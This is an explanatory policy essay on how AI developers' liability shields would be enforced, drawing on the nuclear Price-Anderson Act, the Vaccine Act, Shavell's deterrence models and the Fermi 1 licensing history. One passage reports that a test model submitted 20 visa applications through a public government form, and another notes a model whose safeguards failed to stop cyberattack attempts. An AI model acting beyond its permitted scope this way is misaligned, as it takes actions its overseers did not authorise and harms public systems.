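# Who Would Enforce the Safety Conditions of an AI Liability Shield?

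## The bargain and the agencies involved

If Congress protected AI developers from lawsuits in return for meeting safety conditions, someone would have to set the conditions, check compliance and act on breaches. Lawyers and economists sometimes call this kind of arrangement, in which an industry accepts safety regulation in return for legal protection, a liability bargain. The United States gave nuclear power companies protection from large damages claims in 1957 and gave vaccine makers their own protection in 1986. In both cases, a federal agency already licensed what the companies did and could order them to stop. Since 2025, several politicians have proposed something similar for developers of frontier models, which no American agency currently licenses. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them.

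### Lawsuits, shields and preemption

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay people harmed by one's negligence or defective product. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, surgery stops for a day, and a patient dies. The patient's family might sue the model's developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take that care (perhaps by skipping a test that its competitors run), and that this failure caused the death. Or they might argue that the model was a defective product. In many states that claim can succeed without proof of carelessness, but American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

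Either way, a judge or jury decides after the harm whether the developer did enough, and no agency has to write a rule beforehand. That is an advantage with a new technology, because the prospect of paying damages gives a developer some reason to worry about dangers that no official has thought of yet. Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and any harm beyond that point costs it nothing extra.

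A liability shield is any law that caps, transfers or removes tort liability. In the hospital case, a cap on damages would let the family sue but would limit the developer's total payment to all victims of the attack. Under a government indemnity, a promise to pay damages that another party owes, the family's award would stay the same but the Treasury would pay it. Immunity would end the lawsuit. Under all three, the developer would avoid paying for some of the harm it causes.

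Most American tort law is state law, much of it made by judges case by case. A shield from Congress therefore works through preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law, including state tort claims. A state legislature can also write a shield, but it would cover only claims under that state's law, so it would be of limited use to a company with customers in all fifty states. A federal ban on state AI regulation could also act as a liability shield, depending on whether a few words in the statute extended it to damages claims.

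A liability shield alone protects AI companies without requiring anything from them in return. Regulation turns it into a bargain with the public by giving companies a reason to take care when the threat of lawsuits shrinks. If the agency in charge can't provide that reason, the public has given up its legal claims for very little.

### Two precedents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but a severe reactor accident, however unlikely, could have produced claims far larger than any insurance policy then on sale would cover. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out unless their liability was limited. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957. According to a 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors today, the Act was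 meant to ensure that there would be money for the public after a catastrophe and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping companies away. A reactor's owner bought $60 million of private insurance, the most that insurers would offer, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. Liability for any one accident was capped at the total of $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Congress set this cap by adding up the money available, not by estimating what an accident might cost.

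With vaccines, the worry was supply. Lawsuits in the early 1980s, most of them over the whooping cough vaccine, had driven manufacturers out of the market and raised prices. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation program outside the ordinary courts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services rather than the manufacturer. Officials called special masters, who sit within the US Court of Federal Claims, decide the case. The program is no-fault, so the petitioner need not show that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose funds it. According to Pink Sheet's *Vaccine compensation*, a budget law that President Reagan signed in December 1987 set the original rates at $4.56 for the combined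 diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus shot and 6 cents for the version without whooping cough. The program took its first petitions in 1988. By late 2025 it had paid about $4.8 billion, according to a North Dakota State University handout, *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025), which counts 9,070 petitions that qualified for compensation and 12,150 dismissals. The manufacturers' protection is not absolute, and people unhappy with the result can still go to civil court.

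Neither scheme has cost taxpayers much. The dose tax funded the vaccine program, and the government's share of the nuclear scheme shrank as the industry grew. In 1975 Congress required the owners of large reactors to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after any accident that exhausted the private insurance. When the eightieth large reactor was licensed in November 1982, those pledges reached $400 million. Private insurance had risen to $160 million, bringing the total to $560 million and leaving the government nothing to cover for large reactors. The pool now exceeds $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

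That record is little guide to a really bad accident, though. The Commission's 2021 report puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion, about fifteen times the American pool at the time ($13.4 billion). For damage above the ceiling, victims would depend on Congress, which has committed to consider further relief but has not set any money aside. Preventing such an accident is therefore very important, and it is the licensing agency's job.

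### The agencies

Both industries had a federal licensing agency before they had a liability shield. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear program, including weapons. In 1954 it gave the AEC two more jobs, licensing private reactors and encouraging companies to build them. These two jobs conflicted. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the agency's rules on radiation, reactor safety and siting too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the promoting and the regulating.

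President Ford signed the law that split the AEC on October 11, 1974. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy, date the start of the AEC's two successors to January 19, 1975. The NRC took over licensing and safety. A research and development agency took over most of the rest and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. For its first seventeen years, then, the Price-Anderson Act relied on a regulator that also sponsored the industry, which matters when people cite nuclear power as the model.

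Federal vaccine licensing is much older, dating from the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which Congress passed after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed thirteen children in St. Louis. The government's Hygienic Laboratory did the work and, according to FDA's *The History of Biologics Regulation*, kept the authority as it grew into the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. In 1955, live virus in a polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories paralyzed children, and the NIH office responsible for licensing became a larger and more independent unit, the Division of Biologics Standards.

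The division's scientists both researched and regulated vaccines. The National Library of Medicine attributes the division's transfer to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in July 1972 to the tension between those two roles. A clearer failing was that the division had never reviewed whether the vaccines it licensed worked, while the FDA was already doing such reviews for drugs. The division is now the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research. When Congress protected the manufacturers in 1986, federal officials had been licensing vaccines for eighty-four years, the last fourteen at the FDA.

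The AI bodies are young by comparison, and the American one has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him as promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most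 writing about it still uses the name CAISI.

The center's purpose has changed less than its name. It is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its missions, which include helping companies develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Another is representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The AEC's critics would have recognized this mix of testing an industry and speaking up for it abroad. But the AEC could refuse a license, and CAISI's list includes no similar power.

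Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and studies their risks for the British government. It does not regulate anyone. It sometimes works with CAISI. In July 2026 the two tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Representative Khanna (2026) cited this result in a letter asking Lutnick why CAISI had no permanent director. Such a finding may embarrass a developer or alert its customers, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to act.

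The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator in the ordinary sense. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and the office enforces that law's rules on general-purpose models. Because it is a European regulator, an American shield could hardly depend on it.

Another federal body is the White House "Super Intelligence Force," which Trump announced in October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It coordinates policy from the president's own staff, which gives it influence, but it lacks the statutory powers of the NRC or the FDA.

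### What an agency would need

When the Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the challenge for lawmakers was now to give it enough resources and authority (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Resources and authority are two parts of regulator capacity, which here means the legal authority, expertise, money, access to information and independence that an agency needs to set and enforce safety conditions. An agency can be strong in one part and very weak in another, so each needs its own test.

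- Power to license and inspect: can the agency refuse or withdraw a license, meaning a permission without which the activity is illegal, and can its staff examine a model and the developer's records without an invitation?
- Testable safety conditions: would two competent inspectors, given the same model and the same rule, reach the same verdict?
- Expertise and money: could the agency find out, with its own people and computers, that a developer's safety claim was wrong?
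- Independence: can the agency publish or act on a finding that the industry or the president dislikes?

The US government has power over AI companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the government. Rasser complains that the country has no options between doing nothing and a shutdown. A licensing agency spends most of its time between those extremes, attaching conditions, asking for more evidence, and allowing one use while it holds up another.

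The government has also issued demands without saying how it would enforce them. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The White House responded by requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The announcement did not specify any penalty for a company that failed to report incidents, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

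One agency handles most car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, contrasts this with AI, where Trump in September asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

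## What a liability shield removes and how the law tied it to compliance

When a liability shield weakens the threat of lawsuits, the amount of deterrence a regulator has to replace can be partly calculated. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, supplied much of the theory in two papers he circulated in 1983 and published in 1984.

### The firm too poor to pay

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits tend to do better on knowledge and cost, because a company usually knows its own product better than an official does and courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation does better when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims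 would struggle to trace it to its source.

The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into a formula. A firm spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. But a firm with assets *y*, whose victims will sue with probability *s*, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *s* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two totals are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it does.

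Regulators in the model also have a weakness: they can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so they set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the others. Using regulation and lawsuits together usually works best, and Shavell's numerical example shows why. His firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only tool, the best rule makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. If victims can also sue, and each firm has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, the best rule falls to $70, because fear of lawsuits makes all but the safest firms spend more than that anyway. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, lawsuits add nothing and the best rule goes back up to $86.12.

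The example describes a liability shield when read in reverse. If the firms with $80,000 can no longer be sued, the regulator has to raise its requirement from $70 to $86.12. Even then the public is worse off than before, because the more dangerous firms no longer have any reason to do more than the rule requires.

### A cap and a fine in numbers

Suppose an AI developer could spend $300 million on extra security and testing before releasing a model, and that this would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce the expected damage by $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. A developer liable for all the damage would buy it.

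Congress now caps the developer's liability at $10 billion. The same half-percent cut in the probability of an accident is then worth only $50 million to the developer, which saves $250 million on net by skipping the precaution. A firm takes a precaution costing *x* if *x* is less than Δ*p* × *L*, where Δ*p* is the cut in the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss. Under a cap *C*, it compares *x* with Δ*p* × *C* instead. To restore the incentive, a fine *F* that the firm expects to pay with probability *q* must satisfy *q* × *F* ≥ *x* − Δ*p* × *C*.

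A fine of $1 million a day, the rate in a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes to $365 million over a year. The developer must therefore think the chance that the agency will catch it is about 68% or more ($250 million divided by $365 million). That is a demanding target, because an inspector can quickly see whether a restaurant has sprinklers but would need much longer to find out whether a developer ran a test properly, or ran it on the version of the model it released.

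The answer moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Conditions | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $10 billion cap, $365 million fine | about 68% |
| Full immunity, same fine | about 82% |
| Same cap and fine, but victims would win only half the time | about 75% |
| Same cap, but the agency settles for a quarter of the fine | no chance is high enough |
| Same cap and fine, and the agency also makes a developer it catches take the precaution | about 41% |
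| Same cap, but the penalty is losing a license worth $5 billion | 5% |

The last two rows explain much of the appeal of licensing. If the agency can order the precaution as well as fine the developer, the developer saves money by cheating only if it isn't caught. If the agency can take away the developer's whole business, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, provided the developer believes the agency would do that even to a large company.

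A shield's effect also depends on the developer's wealth. Even with no cap, lawsuits alone would persuade a developer to buy this precaution only if it could pay about $60 billion, since half a percent of $60 billion is $300 million. Alphabet could pay that. A start-up with $5 billion would skip the precaution with or without a shield. For disasters on this scale, a shield therefore reduces safety a good deal at the richest companies and very little at the poorest, which needed regulation anyway.

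The weakest assumption is that anyone knows the probabilities. No developer has data that could distinguish a 1% risk of disaster from a 0.5% one. If its managers believe that the precaution cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, they will value it at $100 million and decline it even under full liability. In Shavell's extension of his model to this problem, the case for regulation gets stronger when a regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate. But the developer of a frontier model may well know more than the agency, and then the agency may not know which precaution to demand.

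The formula also leaves out a company's losses from an accident apart from damages. A reactor owner loses the reactor. A developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers and perhaps its best staff, so the real gap is probably smaller than $250 million, though it is hard to say by how much. But a shield also takes away lawsuits as a source of information, which the formula does not count. People who sue can demand a company's internal documents, and without a lawsuit the agency has to get them by itself.

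Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues against the central exchange in a liability bargain, concluding that obeying regulations should not protect anyone from a negligence suit. His reason is that courts can check precautions at lower cost than regulators. In his example, sprinklers cut the risk of a restaurant fire from 4% to 1%, and checking for them costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so its expected cost for a restaurant with sprinklers is 1% of $500, or $5. Since regulators can't afford to check everything, they write rules for only some precautions. New York's fire code, for instance, covers decorations near open flames but apparently not paper decorations near hot halogen lamps, which a court could still consider in a negligence suit.

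Shavell concedes that this works badly when harm is hard to trace or the injurer can't pay. A restaurant with $10,000 would face an expected liability of $400 for going without sprinklers, far less than the sprinklers cost. So his objection is stronger in a case like the hospital cyberattack, where a large developer could pay for the harm many times over, than in a $100 billion disaster.

### How Price-Anderson works

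The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the current text of the Price-Anderson Act, makes liability insurance a condition of every license for a nuclear power reactor. As a further condition, the NRC can require the owner to sign an indemnity agreement with the government. An owner without insurance would therefore be violating the license it needs to run the reactor.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The insurance and contributions total up to $15.5 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge raises the limit on the industry's liability to about $16.3 billion. For an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors,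 the limit would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would set off its own round of contributions.

Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. They may be less able to pay than the totals suggest. Guttman (2002), in *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, pointed out that a few companies were buying up fleets of reactors, and that a serious accident might close many similar plants at once, cutting off the income their owner needed. At today's rates, the owner of sixteen reactors would owe about $395 million a year. The NRC can guarantee the payments and, in return, require an owner to agree to lose its license automatically if it defaults.

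The industry's cap of $16.3 billion is also much larger than what any one owner stands to lose. Apart from its insurance, the owner of a single reactor risks about $166 million in contributions, whether the accident happens at its own plant or someone else's. Halving a 1% risk of disaster would save it about $830,000 in expected payments. The prospect of losing the plant and the power of the licensing agency must have done far more than liability to make such an owner careful.

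In return for the cap, victims got an advantage in court. In 1966 Congress allowed the AEC to make owners give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident. The current *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars the owner from arguing that it was careful, that the victim was careless, or that a third party or an act of God caused the accident. Victims have three years to sue from when they could reasonably have known about their injury and its cause, which helps people whose cancers appear decades later. They must still show that the accident caused the injury.

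This waiver applies only to what the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* sets two criteria: a substantial offsite release or radiation level, and substantial offsite damage to people or property. The commission decided in 1980 that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify, so people who sued over it did so without the waiver.

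An owner that breaks the safety rules keeps its protection. The cap in the statute has no exception for violations. Under the agreement, the government must pay what it owes even if the owner has failed to meet its own obligations. The agreement outlasts the license and ends only when the radioactive material has left the site. The money is for the public. The worst accidents are the most likely to involve a violation, and if a violation canceled the indemnity, there would be no indemnity money for the victims of those accidents.

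An AI shield could run into the same difficulty, depending on its form. If Congress gave developers immunity and withdrew it from those that broke the rules, victims could sue again. If Congress instead gave developers an indemnity and withdrew it from violators, victims of a bankrupt developer would get nothing. The nuclear scheme avoided this problem by separating compensation from enforcement. Victims were paid under the indemnity agreement, and the agency dealt with violators through fines, orders and its control over their licenses.

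Compliance did help owners in one respect. Guttman reports that courts have generally treated the federal limits on radiation doses as the whole of an owner's duty of care, even where state law would have required more. An owner that stays within the limits has therefore met its duty, which is very close to the defense Shavell opposes. Reactor owners can still face some punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The statute rules them out only where the government would pay.

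The Department of Energy gives the companies that run its nuclear sites a more generous deal, covering all their liability, apparently even for reckless conduct. But the law also lets the department fine them for safety violations, and their employees can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations. As in the worked example, a penalty takes the place of the missing liability.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, which means lawmakers will have to review it less often. Previous versions expired after ten or twenty years, and each time supporters had to defend the Act against critics who called it a subsidy. The NRC's next report on whether the country still needs the Act is due at the end of 2061.

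### Copying the insurance for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying much of this to frontier developers. They alone would be liable for catastrophes, and for near misses that could easily have become catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a higher cap combined with mandatory insurance can make it more careful. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer owns and make it insure the difference. Take a developer with $2 billion, facing the same disaster as before. Without insurance, the precaution saves it $10 million. With insurance up to a $10 billion cap, an insurer that could see the precaution working might take $50 million off the premium. The incentive is five times as large, though still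 well short of the $300 million cost. A developer must also pay premiums every year, even if it thinks the danger is imaginary. This is an advantage because Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that underestimate the risk the most.

Insurers might also act as inspectors. Nuclear insurers send engineers into plants and share their findings with the owners. Power companies also have their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the NRC, which helped get the utility's top executives dismissed. Trout thinks insurers could be more effective than today's public institutions but could not fully replace regulation.

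The nuclear precedent is no evidence that insurance works without a regulator, because nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a federal licensing agency. The institute got its way in that case partly by going to the agency, and Trout lists the constant threat of regulatory action among the reasons the industry policed itself.

Deciding what the policy covers would also be difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should carry. Nuclear law had similar disputes even though radiation can be measured. Guttman describes a court treating a leak of tritium from Swatch watches as a nuclear incident under the Act. Courts disagreed about whether the Act covered deliberate exposure in medical experiments, and after September 11, 2001, it was unclear whether its exclusion for acts of war extended to terrorism.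 An AI policy would face that last question early on, since a foreign government's hackers could misuse the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear.

### The Vaccine Act's conditions

The 1986 Vaccine Act ties protection to compliance much more directly. Most injured people must go through the compensation program before they can sue the manufacturer. If they then sue, the manufacturer is not liable for "unavoidable" side effects as long as it prepared the vaccine properly and supplied proper directions and warnings. It can meet its duty to warn by informing doctors rather than each patient.

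If a manufacturer shows that it followed the FDA's rules in all material respects, the law presumes that its warnings were adequate. The injured person can defeat that presumption by showing that the company committed fraud, or deliberately and wrongfully withheld information, while seeking approval, or that it withheld safety information afterwards. The injured person can also defeat it by proving that the company was careless despite following the rules, but this takes "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Act also frees compliant manufacturers from punitive damages, with similar exceptions for fraud, withheld information and other illegal conduct.

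Unlike a reactor owner, a vaccine maker that breaks the rules can lose some of its liability protection. Victims can still be compensated when this happens, because their money comes from a separate fund that remains available whatever the company did. The exception for withheld information also helps the regulator, which depends on companies for much of what it knows. An AI shield could copy this exception by withdrawing protection from a developer that hid dangerous test results. However, somebody has to discover what the company hid, and the injured person is badly placed to do that.

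### Who improves the design?

The Act left open the large question of whether a victim could sue over a vaccine's design. A vaccine can be correctly made and carry every warning the FDA wants, and still cause more side effects than another design would have.

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she had her first seizures, within a day of a shot against whooping cough, diphtheria and tetanus. The compensation program rejected her parents' claim, so they sued the manufacturer, by then part of Wyeth, arguing that a safer design had been available. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2.

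Justice Scalia's majority opinion rests mainly on the word "unavoidable." He reasoned that a different design could avoid almost any side effect, so allowing design claims would make the word meaningless. Product liability law recognizes defects in manufacture, warnings and design, and Congress had mentioned only the first two. He also thought the arrangement was a sensible bargain, since manufacturers funded the compensation program through their sales and in exchange avoided expensive lawsuits and the occasional outsized verdict. He believed government experts would judge vaccine designs better than juries could.

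Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that no such experts were doing the job. The FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but not whether it is the best design available, and it does not make a company redesign a licensed product when the science advances. Lawsuits had pushed companies to improve their designs, and the ruling left what she called "a regulatory vacuum." Competition was unlikely to fill it, because many vaccines had only one or two makers.

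Scalia's opinion lends her some support. He observed that the FDA had never issued regulations setting out the criteria it uses to decide whether a vaccine is safe and effective. He took this as a sign that Congress did not expect courts to second-guess designs. But it also means that manufacturers were protected without any published standard for design.

The history of the whooping cough vaccine offers mixed evidence. A gentler version, made from parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells, replaced the kind that Hannah received. Japan had been using it since 1981, but the FDA did not license it for American infants until 1996. The improvement came after Congress had protected the manufacturers, which counts against Sotomayor's fear. But it came slowly, and when companies could not yet be sure that the courts would throw out design claims.

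The Act told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to promote childhood vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects, set up a task force of the heads of the NIH, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and report to Congress every two years. Scalia cited this duty to show that the Act had other ways to improve vaccine designs.

The task force issued its final recommendations in 1998 and disbanded. In 2017 the Informed Consent Action Network, a group critical of vaccines, asked the health department for copies of the reports to Congress, and later sued to get them. In a court stipulation of July 2018, the department said it had searched its files and found none. The missing files suggest that for many years nobody in the department or in Congress was paying attention to one of the public's main safeguards in the bargain, though they don't prove that no secretary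 ever sent a report.

The Act lets any person sue a secretary who neglects such duties. In 2025 a lawyer sued the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., under this provision, with money from Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead. That August the department revived the task force under the director of the NIH and promised Congress a first report within two years.

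## How nuclear and vaccine regulators licensed and inspected

The health department could neglect its duty to promote safer vaccines because vaccine sales continued whether or not it acted. Under licensing, by contrast, a company has to wait until the agency acts. The AEC and the vaccine regulators could both withhold approval at several points between a product's design and its use, but how much this protected the public depended on their willingness to do so.

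### A reactor's path through the AEC

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it illegal to build or run a private reactor without the AEC's permission. A company first needed a construction permit, which the law treated as a kind of license. After building the plant, it needed a second license to operate it.

Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes a licensing process that began well before a company applied. The company's engineers met AEC staff, often many times and always in private, to find out whether the project was feasible and which technical problems remained. The staff told them that safety was the company's responsibility. The company had to work out what could go wrong, show that a serious accident was very unlikely, and provide a second line of defense in case one happened. It also had to study the site's earthquakes, weather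 and groundwater, and estimate how many people would live nearby in the future.

The results went into a hazards summary report. Several AEC divisions then checked different parts of the application. One looked at the company's finances, because members of Congress feared that a builder short of money would cut corners. The two most important reviews were of the hazards report, one by the AEC's hazards staff and one by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts. The staff then made a recommendation to the AEC's five commissioners, who voted.

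The commissioners could refuse a permit, grant it, or grant it with conditions. AEC rules let them issue a provisional permit to a company that could not yet supply all the technical information. The commissioners needed only "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site "without undue risk" to the public. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that the agency would probably have to give provisional permits to all the early demonstration power reactors. The designs were new, and the AEC had few written standards for judging them.

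Construction usually took several years. The company then filed a final hazards report, the staff and the advisory committee reviewed it, and the commissioners voted again. The company also needed a license for its fuel, which the government owned, and its operators needed their own licenses. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had asked Congress to drop the requirement for operator licenses and let companies choose their own operators. Senator John Bricker of Ohio replied that the whole community might have an interest in the matter if someone pulled the wrong lever. Congress kept the requirement, and operators had to pass a practical test and a medical examination.

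| Step | What the AEC could demand | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Accident analysis, site data, proof of funds and skill | To process an incomplete file |
| Staff and committee review | More calculations, experiments or design changes | A favorable recommendation |
| Public hearing (required from 1957) | Evidence, and answers to objectors | A permit that the evidence did not support |
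| Construction permit | Tests to complete before start-up | Permission to build |
| Operating license | A final hazards report and a gradual rise in power | Fuel, start-up or full power |

The hearing was the weakest of these steps at first. The AEC could hold one before it voted on a permit, but in its first power reactor cases it issued the permit and then gave objectors thirty days to ask for a hearing. Objectors had little information to use, because the staff's analysis and the committee's report were internal documents and the commissioners met in private. The law also gave the AEC a reason to be lenient with developers by limiting it to the minimum regulation needed to protect the public, at a time when the AEC was also trying to get the industry started.

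### Fermi 1

On January 7, 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 miles from the center of Toledo. The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. Less than six weeks earlier, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test that its scientists knew might cause a meltdown. An operator had used the slower of two ways to shut it down.

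Under some conditions, the Idaho reactor's chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas in a safe design it slows down. The advisory committee wanted proof that this could not happen in the reactor planned near Detroit. It also wanted better evidence that the reactor's containment would hold if the core melted and the molten fuel collected into a new critical mass. On June 6, 1956, the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It doubted that enough evidence would arrive before the planned start-up.

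The letter was a compromise among members who disagreed about how much the proposed experiments would settle. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on breeders, put his own confidence at about 95% and some colleagues' as low as 50%. He was more worried that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote to the committee's secretary that there would be surprises in a technology this new, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept.

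The AEC's staff accepted that these problems were real but expected the company to solve them before start-up. On August 1 the commissioners voted 3–1 for a provisional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program." Thomas Murray voted against. He asked his colleagues to disclose the split vote in the press release, and they refused. The AEC issued the permit on August 4, four days before a groundbreaking ceremony that Strauss had already told Congress he would attend.

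The public knew about the committee's doubts only because Murray had read its conclusions to a House subcommittee in June. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, then asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused.

Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the Joint Committee that year, wanted to open up the process. The AEC opposed him, arguing that compulsory hearings would cause delays and that advisory committee members would be less candid if their reports were public. But the AEC badly wanted Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act, so Anderson put his reforms into the same bill, and the commissioners reluctantly supported it. Congress passed the Act as *Public Law 85-256* (1957), with the stated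 purposes of protecting the public and encouraging the industry. The Act made the advisory committee permanent, required it to review every power reactor application and publish its reports, and made a public hearing compulsory for each application.

Representative Chet Holifield of California proposed an amendment that went further and barred the AEC from licensing a reactor if the committee's report was adverse. The House rejected it overwhelmingly. The AEC could still license a reactor after an adverse report, but it could no longer keep the report secret.

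Meanwhile, three labor unions with members around Detroit and Toledo had challenged the permit. Their motives were partly political, since they wanted the government, rather than private utilities, to develop nuclear power, and Democrats on the Joint Committee had encouraged them. The AEC held hearings in 1957 and confirmed the permit in 1959. In June 1960 a federal appeals court set it aside, partly because the AEC had not shown "compelling reasons" for putting a reactor so close to so many people. The company got permission to keep building while the case went to the Supreme Court. By December it had filled the reactor's main cooling system with liquid sodium.

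The U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit by 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that the AEC did not have to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation, because reactor designs were changing quickly and problems that looked insoluble might be solved while the plant was being built. The AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until it decided on the operating license. If it then refused the license, the company would lose its money. The company had accepted that risk, and the AEC had no right to take the money into account.

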